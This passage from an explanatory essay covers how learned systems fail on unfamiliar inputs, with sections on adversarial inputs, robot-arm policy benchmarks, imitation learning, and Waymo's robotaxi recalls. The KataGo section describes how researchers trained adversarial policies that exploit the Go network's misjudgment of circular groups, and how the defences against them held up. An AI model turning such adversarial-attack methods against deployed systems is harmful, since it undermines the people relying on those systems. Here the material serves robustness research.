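Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference partly to normalisation and to bounded outputs, such as probabilities. These cannot be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues also saw outputs approach the default in networks trained with squared error, whose outputs are unbounded, and saw the signal shrink without normalisation. Rocha and colleagues consider the default answer more dangerous in some respects, since a plausible average arouses less suspicion than an absurdly large number. That worry is reasonable for an age estimate, but less so for a program that abstains by default.

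### Inputs that keep the signal strong

Kang and colleagues also found unfamiliar inputs that moved outputs away from the default. When they added impulse noise, which alters scattered pixels, to photographs of faces, the age network's signal grew and it estimated higher ages. They suspect that the network had learnt to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Blurring the same faces moved the estimates towards the default, as expected. Unfamiliarity alone was therefore not enough to predict which way the estimates would move.

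The other exception was adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network. Kang and colleagues changed images of digits in the way that most increased the classifier's error. The unfamiliarity score rose, but the outputs moved further from the default, and the signal was stronger than for normal digits at every layer. The researchers suggest that this method favours inputs that align closely with the weights. They cannot yet fully explain when the default answer can be relied on, and someone searching for mistakes will look for cases where it fails.

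### KataGo and the circular groups

Even an extremely strong policy can have such cases, as the Go program KataGo shows. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo's network processes the board much as an image classifier processes a picture, then suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program improves on these suggestions by searching possible continuations. It learnt mainly by playing against itself.

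*Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, but he received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son quotes him as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) had already trained a program that beat KataGo in even games. This adversary learnt only from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, whose network it could consult while planning. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won all 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time playing without search. With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than any person, but the adversary still won 97 percent of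 1,000 games. When KataGo used ten million steps per move, which would take over an hour for each move on a good home computer, the adversary won 72 percent of 50 games.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a closed ring. For most of a lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. A network that ignored the board would presumably estimate about 50 percent, since one side wins each practice game and the other loses, so KataGo's estimate was far from a default answer. The stones and the board are familiar and only their arrangement is unusual, which may be why the signal from the input did not fade.

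Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, because KataGo ended the game too early by passing. The researchers fixed this with an explicit rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed. Nobody has found an equally simple rule for the rings.

KataGo's developers instead trained it on positions with such rings, starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from them beginning in December 2022. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 network, even without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1 percent of 2,000 games. But after Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 steps per move.

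In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. For one, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against the result. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which first combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did. Its 27 percent figure comes from the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*.

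| Defence | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 network | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice with rings, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice with rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

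The rates show that no defence held against an adversary trained to beat it. They can't be used to rank the defences exactly, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the vision transformer was a weaker player to begin with. The nine rounds gave partial protection. Another adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defended network's computing power, won 81 percent of games at 512 steps per move but only 4 percent at 4,096.

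KataGo's main developer had suggested that the original type of network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on larger groups. Such a method would be a shortcut, but the vision transformer has the same weakness, so the type of network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions. But the defended networks had trained on many rings and still misjudged new variants, even though the differences are subtle to people and don't make the variants harder to defend against. Adding examples helped the networks much more with the variants in those examples than with other variants.

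Nothing in KataGo's record had pointed to this weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Once they had found it, KataGo's mistake became easy to predict and even to exploit. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program without help from a computer. Later attacks were partly predictable. Most of the reliable ones used rings again, but one adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91 percent of games at 512 steps per move by getting it to give away two stones for no reason, a mistake unrelated to rings.

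## Robot arms: what happens when the scene is rearranged

Many robot arms fail after a simple change, such as someone moving a bowl to another part of the table. Exposing these failures doesn't require a specially trained adversary like the one Wang and colleagues needed to find KataGo's weakness.

A vision-language-action policy takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers usually start with a model that has already learnt from images and text, then train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of an arm doing a task successfully. In this method, called imitation learning, the policy learns to output the movement the demonstrator made in the same situation. OpenVLA, a public policy with about seven billion weights, describes each movement with a few numbers, rounds each number to one of 256 values, and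 treats these values as extra words in its vocabulary. It can then predict the next movement the way a language model predicts the next word.

Researchers commonly compare such policies on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 household tasks in four groups of ten. The best policies succeed in more than 95 percent of attempts. However, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks. The instructions, objects and surroundings are the same, and the objects' starting positions differ by amounts a person can hardly see.

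### Moving the objects

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA and two policies from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5, after changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. They gave each policy 50 attempts per task. The table shows the lowest and highest average success rates among the four groups of tasks.

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–99% | 82–98% | 93–98% |
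| Objects look different | 81–98% | 79–95% | 92–98% |
| Instruction reworded | 96–98% | 82–97% | 93–97% |
| Different surroundings | 0–98% | 27–60% | 46–73% |
| Objects in other places | 0% | 0–2% | 8–38% |
| Different task with familiar objects and actions | 0% | 0% | 0–1% |

The policies made almost the same movement when the researchers moved the target object, removed it or replaced it with something unrelated. In one test, a tin of alphabet soup stood where the salad dressing had been in training, and the arm picked up the soup. The policies used position as a shortcut, much as the CoinRun agent relied on the coin's place at the end of every level. The movement was wrong, but anyone who had seen the demonstrations and a few such failures could have predicted it.

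Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies rely on rote memorisation of movements and layouts. This fits the results for moved objects, but changing the surroundings would not affect a policy that only replayed a stored movement. In new surroundings, OpenVLA succeeded in 98 percent of attempts at one group of tasks and in none at another, so it used the images in some way, perhaps to recognise which familiar scene it was in.

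When the objects were moved, π0.5's success rate varied sharply between tasks. It succeeded in at most 2 percent of attempts on 28 of the 40 tasks, at least 88 percent on seven, and somewhere in between on the other five. A forecaster who gave every attempt the overall average of 21 percent would have an expected Brier score of 0.165. Someone who knew the success rate for each task would score about 0.03, but they would first have to watch the policy try each task in its new layout. The scores on the original layout were nearly all above 90 percent and gave no indication of which tasks the policy would still complete after the change.

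Success also depended on the distance. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units in the simulator. π0.5 still had some success up to 0.4 units, but beyond that its success rate also dropped to zero.

### Cameras, lighting and starting poses

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on seven kinds of change. The next table gives percentage success rates for four of them. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that outputs exact numbers for each movement, and UniVLA is another publicly available policy.

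| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Outside camera moved | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm starts in another pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Instruction rewritten | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Blur, fog and other noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
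| Objects added or moved | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

A camera on the arm's wrist helps because it sees the object from close up, and its view stays much the same when the outside camera moves or the lights change. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the outside view, three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of attempts. When they blacked out both views, the success rate fell to nearly zero.

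Some of the changes are modest, as Fei and colleagues say, but others are large. They turned the camera by as little as 2 degrees, but they also moved it up to twice as far away, or swung it around the scene within cones of up to 75 degrees. The scores combine small and large changes, so they do not show how much a small camera movement affects performance. The benchmark's five difficulty levels do not separate changes by size either, because Fei and colleagues assigned the levels by counting how many of four policies solved each variant. Those four policies are bound to do worse at higher levels, whatever the size of the change.

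In Fei and colleagues' object tests, π0 succeeded in 70 percent of attempts, compared with almost none when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects. The tests differ, however, because Fei and colleagues' score also includes scenes in which they only added distracting objects. Most policies handled those scenes, but moving the target lowered success much more. Zhou and colleagues also moved objects to different regions of the scene, while Fei and colleagues shifted the target without changing its essential relations to other objects.

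Forecasting the effect of several changes from tests of single changes is risky. If two changes each halve the success rate and act independently, a quarter of the successes should remain when both occur. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 attempts per pair, and found that success was consistently lower than this kind of calculation predicts.

### Does the arm follow instructions?

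A policy that still works when its instructions are reworded might understand them or might ignore them. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the tasks that involve picking up a particular object. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and success fell to nearly zero because the arm tended to go for the original object. Zhou and colleagues found that a policy made the same movement when they replaced the instruction with meaningless letters.

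If each training scene comes with only one instruction, the images alone determine what to do, so the policy can do well in training without using the instruction. But the policies do not ignore language completely. Deleting the instruction considerably hurt performance on the longer tasks, and π0's performance fell by 33 percentage points when Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions. Some of the reworded instructions are hard even for people to understand. For example, "Push the plate to the front of the stove" became a request to propel "the flat surface used for holding food" towards an area for adjusting cooking heat.

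Zhou and colleagues also combined two familiar instructions. A policy could put the bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but consistently failed when asked to do both in sequence.

### Why small errors grow

A policy can also end up in an unfamiliar situation through its own mistakes, because it was trained on situations that resulted from the demonstrator's actions rather than its own. Suppose an arm closes its gripper slightly too far to the left and pushes a cup over. If no demonstration contains a cup on its side, the next movement is more likely to be wrong too, which can lead to an even less familiar situation.

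Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how serious this can be. Let ε be the average chance of a mistake per step in the situations that the demonstrator meets, and *T* the number of steps in the task. If every step costs between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total cost is at most

demonstrator's cost + T²ε

If a policy with an error rate of 0.001 per step always stayed in familiar situations, its expected number of errors over a 100-step task would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 errors, a hundred times as many.

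The bound allows for the worst case. Since ε is an average over the whole task, the policy could have a 10 percent chance of a mistake at the first step and no chance of one later. If that mistake ruins all 100 steps, the expected number of errors is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the risk is the same at every step and the first mistake still ruins everything after it, the expected number is about 4.9. Doubling the task's length doubles the figure for familiar situations to 0.2 and quadruples the bound to 40. At 1,000 steps the bound reaches 1,000 errors, one for every step, so it no longer rules anything out.

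Most mistakes are less damaging, because the task can still succeed if someone acts sensibly afterwards. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proved a tighter bound for such tasks in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a single wrong action adds at most *u* to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε, which is 0.5 in the example if *u* is 5. But ε here is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, and ordinary demonstrations do not provide that rate.

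Fei and colleagues' tests give some idea of that error rate because they started the arm in poses that no demonstration had started from. This resembles what happens after an error, although a small error may leave the arm closer to the demonstrated poses. The ten policies succeeded in between 4 and 50 percent of these attempts. The taxi networks had a similar problem after a forced turn.

### Corrections from the demonstrator

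Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect training examples in the situations that the policy reaches. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and a first policy learns to imitate the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The demonstrator says what the right action would have been in each situation that came up.
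4. The developers add these answers to the old data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

During the early rounds, the demonstrator can also take control part of the time, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with situations a better policy would never reach.

With enough rounds, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. This guarantee requires that some policy of the chosen type can imitate the demonstrator well in all the situations collected, and the number of rounds needed grows roughly with the length of the task. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger did better than earlier methods in a racing game, where a person demonstrated, and in *Super Mario Bros.*, where a planning program did.

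DAgger takes more work with a robot arm, because somebody has to supervise while the policy makes mistakes such as knocking things over. It also covers only the situations that come up during training. An arm trained this way would learn what to do after missing a bowl in its usual place, but it wouldn't learn to find the bowl somewhere else unless the developers moved the bowl between training rounds.

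### More varied training

Developers can vary the scenes in the training data. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings of successful attempts, with new camera angles, lighting, textures, wording, noise and extra objects. Its overall success rate on their benchmark rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. Most of the gain came from tests with moved cameras, where the success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent. With new starting poses, it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent.

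The way the recordings were made explains this pattern well. Movements from the original demonstrations were replayed in altered scenes, and only the successful attempts were kept. The policy could therefore learn that the same movement is right when the scene looks different, but the recordings contained no new starting poses, no moved target objects and hardly any new movements. The camera result also overstates how well the policy copes with new views, because the training and test camera angles differed by only 5 degrees.

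Broad training at an earlier stage does not guarantee robustness either. OpenVLA was first trained on over 970,000 recordings from several types of robot. In Fei and colleagues' tests, the original OpenVLA succeeded in 76.5 percent of attempts on the unchanged tasks, but in only 1.1 percent with the camera moved. But Zhou and colleagues attribute π0.5's better results after objects were moved partly to its broader training data. Physical Intelligence claims "open-world generalization" in the title of the paper that introduced π0.5. LIBERO is a poor test of that claim because the version of π0.5 in these experiments was trained further on LIBERO's fixed layouts, which may have undone some of the benefit of the broader training. Trials in real rooms absent from the training data would be more informative, particularly if someone other than the developer scored them.

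Newer policies do much better in simulation. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy called ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75 percent of attempts on LIBERO and 80.03 percent on the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus, without extra training on the variants. Fei and colleagues achieved about the same result by training on altered scenes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its policy succeeded in 98.2 percent of attempts on the original tasks and 87.8 percent on the variants, 2.1 points more than π0.5. It succeeded in 96.2 percent of attempts from new starting poses, while no policy in Fei and colleagues' tests exceeded about 50 percent. The two 2026 results are only roughly comparable because the policies were trained differently.

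Changing the starting pose therefore need not cause a catastrophic drop in performance for a policy that learns from demonstrations. Both papers still find that performance is clearly worse in altered scenes than in familiar ones. *ΔWAM* lists viewpoint changes and large rearrangements of objects as unsolved, and these were also among the hardest changes in 2025.

### Writing the regularities in

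Designers can also give a robot information about its environment so that it does not have to learn everything from examples. Battaje, Bernhard and colleagues (2026) at the Technische Universität Berlin did this with a system called AICON, described in *Building Generalization Into Behavior Generation Via Adaptive Compositions of Regularities*. They chose a problem simple enough that they could identify every relevant regularity. A simulated robot on a flat surface has to stay at a set distance from a target. It can see the target's direction and apparent size but cannot measure the distance.

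The designers wrote four regularities into the system as equations:

- Over short periods, the robot and the target keep the same velocity.
- When the robot moves one way, a stationary object appears to move the other way by the same amount.
- When the robot moves sideways, near objects shift more in its view than far ones.
- When the robot moves forwards, near objects grow faster in its view than far ones.

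The third regularity lets the robot calculate its distance from a target using its own speed and the rate at which the target's direction changes. If the robot moves sideways at speed *v* without turning, the direction of a stationary target at distance *d* changes at v/d radians per second. At one metre per second, that is about 29 degrees per second for a target two metres away and about 6 for one ten metres away.

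To choose a movement, AICON calculates how a small change in each motor command would affect an objective function, and adjusts the commands to lower it. The function is the squared difference between the estimated and desired distance, plus a term for how uncertain the estimate is. When the estimate matches the desired distance but is uncertain, moving sideways can still lower the function by reducing the uncertainty. AICON's explicit equations describe how the world works, and none of them is a rule of conduct in Turing's sense, such as "move sideways when unsure".

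When Battaje and colleagues removed the regularity about sideways movement, the robot began to move forwards and backwards instead, using changes in apparent size. It also approached large targets more directly and moved sideways more for small ones, which the designers had not anticipated. This makes sense because a large object's apparent size changes more as the robot approaches.

The researchers then made the target move, although they had designed AICON for stationary ones. AICON stayed close to the desired distance. Two controllers that used the same regularities with a fixed strategy did worse, as did a policy without memory that was trained by reinforcement learning on stationary targets. A second learned policy, which had memory, eventually matched AICON. Both learned policies were trained under the same condition, so a suitable network design supplied some of the inductive bias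 that the Berlin designers wrote in by hand.

AICON behaved appropriately in 16 of 17 scenarios, which included obstacles, a restricted field of view and a robot with two driven wheels that could not move sideways. In several scenarios, the researchers first updated the equations to describe the new conditions, for example by adding a component for each obstacle. They did not redesign the behaviour, but they had to know what had changed, which a household robot would often have to find out for itself.

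The robot failed only when it controlled its acceleration and had no measurement of its speed. Acceleration gives only the change in speed, so a robot that has sped up by one metre per second could have gone from 0 to 1 or from 5 to 6. Anyone with the equations could have predicted this failure before the test. Predicting a failure from the weights of OpenVLA or π0 is much harder.

An arm in a kitchen needs many more regularities than a robot that keeps its distance, and designers can't write all of them down. Battaje and colleagues give the example of fabric, which engineers can simulate but whose motion they can't describe compactly. They suggest that a system could learn such regularities from data one at a time and combine them with the ones its designers already know. Members of the same group had already run AICON on physical robots, but without explicitly testing it in unfamiliar conditions.

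## Waymo's robotaxis: dark signals, floods and closed freeways

A driver who sees red and green together on Turing's faulty traffic light might decide it is safest to stop, but Turing added that "some further difficulty may well arise from this decision later". Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in more than ten US cities, faced several situations of this kind in 2025 and 2026. Its cars encountered thousands of dark traffic lights in one day, a flooded road, closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic.

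### What controls the car

The robot arms' policies turned camera images directly into movements, but Waymo's cars combine neural networks with other components. The networks recognise objects in the sensor data and help predict how other road users will move. Waymo also gives the cars detailed maps, limits where and when they may drive, and employs remote staff who confirm decisions when a car requests it.

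A car may drive into a closed lane because a network failed to recognise the cones, the software ranked another danger higher, the map lacked the closure, or a member of staff gave a wrong answer. Outsiders can't attribute the error to a learned policy unless Waymo publishes the cause. US companies that recall vehicles must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, on a form with a field for the cause. Waymo left this field blank in its filings on flooded roads and freeway construction zones, although the construction-zone filing gives a partial explanation under another heading.

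An earlier recall shows why the cause matters. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its red lights were still flashing. The defect description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features that Waymo had designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles. If one of these features made the cars move, the mistake came from something engineers added deliberately, and nobody could have predicted it from the training data alone. The recall may not have solved the problem. NHTSA began a new inquiry in November 2026, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

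### Approved operating conditions

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to handle, which can include places, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the domain of a driverless service. Waymo's map of its Northern California domain includes an expansion that the DMV approved on 21 November 2025. In its recall filings, Waymo uses the similar phrase "approved scope of operation", and it can narrow this scope itself within a day.

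People define an operational design domain in words and on maps, while the training distribution depends on what the data contain. A street can therefore be well inside the approved area even if the training data contain nothing like that street under half a metre of water. The domain's boundary also doesn't indicate how often a condition will occur or how many cars will encounter it at once.

### Seven thousand dark signals

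On 20 December 2025, a power cut that affected 130,000 customers at one point left many of San Francisco's traffic lights dark. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped mid-ride across the city, some in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company designed its system to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. This sounds like an explicit rule, although engineers could also produce such behaviour through training. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and says they worked during smaller outages. On that Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog built up. InsideEVs, a car news site, explains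 that people had to review each request while the car waited.

A small overload can cause long delays. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute. If eight arrive each minute, most cars get an answer quickly. If twelve arrive, the queue grows by two every minute, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach the front. Each car behaves as it would in a small outage, and the traffic jam comes from the number of cars.

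Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have to move certain cars first or several together. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or stalled cars, so nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate from the 7,000 crossings. Someone inside the company could probably have predicted the backlog from the number of cars, the number of staff and the rate of requests in earlier outages, without knowing anything about the neural networks. Stopping to ask is safe for one car but not for hundreds on the same streets, so the precaution caused the sort of later difficulty that Turing had in mind.

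During the outage, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional outages so that cars could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. California's rules for 2026 address the consequences of such jams. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and clear their cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order.

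### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt.

The car had detected the danger but responded to it wrongly. The filing describes the defect as slowing without stopping on "higher speed roadways", which suggests a rare combination of deep water and a fairly fast road. Stopping on such a road risks a rear-end collision, so slowing down may have been a compromise that makes sense for a large puddle. The filing does not give a reason.

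Waymo recalled all 3,791 cars with the software and estimated that every one had the defect. A mechanical fault often affects only some of the recalled vehicles, but these cars all run the same software. Unlike the hundred BERT runs, copies of one finished policy have the same weights, so a mistake by one car is strong evidence of what the others will do in the same place.

Waymo made its first repair on the day of the incident. It used weather controls and map changes to further restrict when and where its cars could drive, so that they would be less likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. This did not change how a car reacts to water. Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing a final remedy, and NHTSA replied that Waymo would have to file an amended report describing it. The restrictions apparently did not exclude enough. In May, Waymo suspended its whole service in Atlanta, San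 Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, attributed the suspension to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas.

A test with real or simulated deep water on a 40-mile-per-hour road would probably have revealed the problem. But someone would have had to think of that combination, and tests on slower streets might have given no warning.

### Thirteen entries to closed freeways

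Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which its cars drove into construction zones. One happened in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April, when cars drove past signs marking the ramps as closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learns of closures and responds to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

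Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone, with lights and signs around it and police in the distance. The police chased the car until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

Cones and closure signs are common on American roads, so the unfamiliar element was probably their arrangement or something else happening nearby. According to the filing, the software in the May cases failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

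A wrong priority can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose a program adds up penalties for each possible path and takes the path with the lowest total. Driving in a closed lane adds 10 points, and passing close to a hazard adds 15. On most journeys some path avoids both, so the car would behave the same way if the two numbers were swapped. When a hazard blocks the only open lane, the car moves into the closed one, because 10 is less than 15. The flight-booking assistant had the same weakness, since its wrong weights never showed in its past choices. It is unclear from the filing whether people wrote Waymo's priorities or training produced them.

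Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June. From 16 June it installed software that recognises construction zones better and prioritises them over other freeway hazards. The software also slows the car when it detects that it may already be in a construction zone, because a car in a closed lane may meet increasingly unfamiliar situations, much as a robot arm's small errors grow. Waymo also improved warning of planned closures and added more help from remote staff. It began to return to freeways on 25 June.

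### Closed lanes again

The problem came back in the autumn, and in a filing of 19 November Waymo recalled its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 cars over closed freeway lanes. Citing the recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

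The California DMV had already banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the agency pointed to three cars that had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The agency also stressed that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action in response to those in May.

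The DMV's other example was a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, one or more police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, keeping traffic behind them so that a gap opens up ahead. Hogan recalls in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. The Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. It is often reasonable to pass a slow vehicle that moves from lane to lane, or to avoid a police car that swerves in front, but this car did not respond to the weaving as a signal that the police were closing the road.

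Of the 24 cases in the June and November filings, 15 happened on 19 April, 18 May or 9 November. One would expect such clusters when cars with identical software meet the same closures. Someone who knew that one car had entered a closed lane could have predicted with some confidence that the next car on that stretch would do the same. They wouldn't need to know why the first car made the mistake, but the prediction is useful only if Waymo learns of the mistake before the next car arrives.

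The number of incidents alone can't show whether the June software helped. If Waymo had many more cars on freeways by autumn, it could have had fewer incidents per mile than in spring. Researchers could force detours on the simulated taxis in Manhattan as often as they wanted and measure the failure rate exactly, but calculating a failure rate on real roads also requires counting all the closures that cars passed correctly.

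### An officer out of sight

The second recall of 19 November also covered 4,488 cars. It followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer told it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward, hitting a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

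NHTSA's *Report 30270-14977* may describe the same collision, but the public version gives only the month, May, and not the day. In the report, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, and drove on after the cross traffic had cleared. The report lists the car's speed as 8 miles per hour and records damage but no injuries.

The car recognised the hand signal at least well enough to stop. People know that an order to stop still applies when a lorry hides the officer, but a policy that relies too heavily on current sensor input can set off again once the officer is out of view. The school-bus cases look similar, since those cars also stopped correctly and then set off too soon, but the published accounts do not establish a common cause.

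Waymo started installing an update for hand signals in mid-September and finished on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The accounts of the recall mention only one collision, so they don't show how often cars had misread an officer without hitting anything.

### Rules and limits as repairs

Waymo has repaired its system partly by changing what the software does and partly by keeping cars away from difficult situations. The table lists these two kinds of repair separately.

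| Problem | Limits on where or when cars drive | Changes to software, information or staff |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Service paused during the outage | Information about regional outages |
| Floods | Weather controls and changed maps; later, service suspended in four cities | Final remedy still in development at the time of the filing |
| Closed freeways, spring | Freeway driving restricted in April and May | Better recognition, new priorities, lower speed, more remote help |
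| Closed freeways, autumn | No driverless freeway trips in any state | Remedy still in development in late November |
| Police hand signals | None reported | Software update |

A limit on where cars may drive is an explicit rule, and its effect is easy to predict. Nobody has to understand a neural network to know that a car confined to surface streets won't enter a closed freeway lane. Waymo can also apply such a limit within hours, while the June software came about four weeks after the events in the Bay Area. But passengers lose part of the service, and the cars would presumably make the same mistakes again if Waymo lifted the limit without changing anything else.

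A limit also helps only if someone knows where the danger will be. Forecasters warn of many floods, and road agencies announce most construction, but a burst water main or a traffic break comes without notice, and the car has to deal with it on arrival. Waymo took its first measures in April, after incidents at planned closures in Phoenix, and a month later its cars drove between cones in California.

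Changes to the software can reach situations that nobody has mapped, but they are harder to check. Waymo's filing doesn't specify whether the new priority of construction zones comes from an added rule, a retrained network or both. Turing's worry applies to this priority too. A car that avoids closed lanes above all else may meet a hazard that it can escape only through one, and an officer may sometimes wave traffic into a closed lane. Engineers can add an exception for each of these cases, but they then have to test each exception.

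### Average safety and rare situations

None of this shows that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and the crash figures suggest that they are safer. Waymo claims that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than people do in similar driving. The Los Angeles Times' independent analysis of federal data, cited in its article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. That analysis doesn't compare Waymo with human drivers, but the newspaper also describes the cars as relatively safe and says they cause few significant injuries.

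The same article reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. Both findings can be true. If accidents triple while the distance driven quadruples, for example, the rate per mile falls by a quarter. For someone choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi with a driver, the rate matters more than the total.

But a robotaxi can have a good average safety record and still behave very badly in a rare situation. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash per million miles and robotaxis have 0.05. Suppose a robotaxi also meets a certain kind of lane closure once per million miles, and has a serious crash at one in 50 of them. Those crashes add up to 0.02 per million miles, well within the total of 0.05. If a human driver has a serious crash at only one in 10,000 such closures, the robotaxi is 200 times as dangerous there, though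 still 20 times as safe overall. The overall figure would therefore mislead a road worker at the closure about the risk.

Even a crash-free record may not show that the cars handle the closure safely. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its probability is below about 3/*n*, because a higher probability would produce at least one event more than 95 percent of the time. Waymo reported over 100 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. If its cars encountered the closure once per million miles, they would have encountered it about 100 times. Even if none of these encounters led to a crash, the risk could still be as high as 3 percent each time. The cars also share software and may encounter the same closure within minutes of each other, so the trials are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

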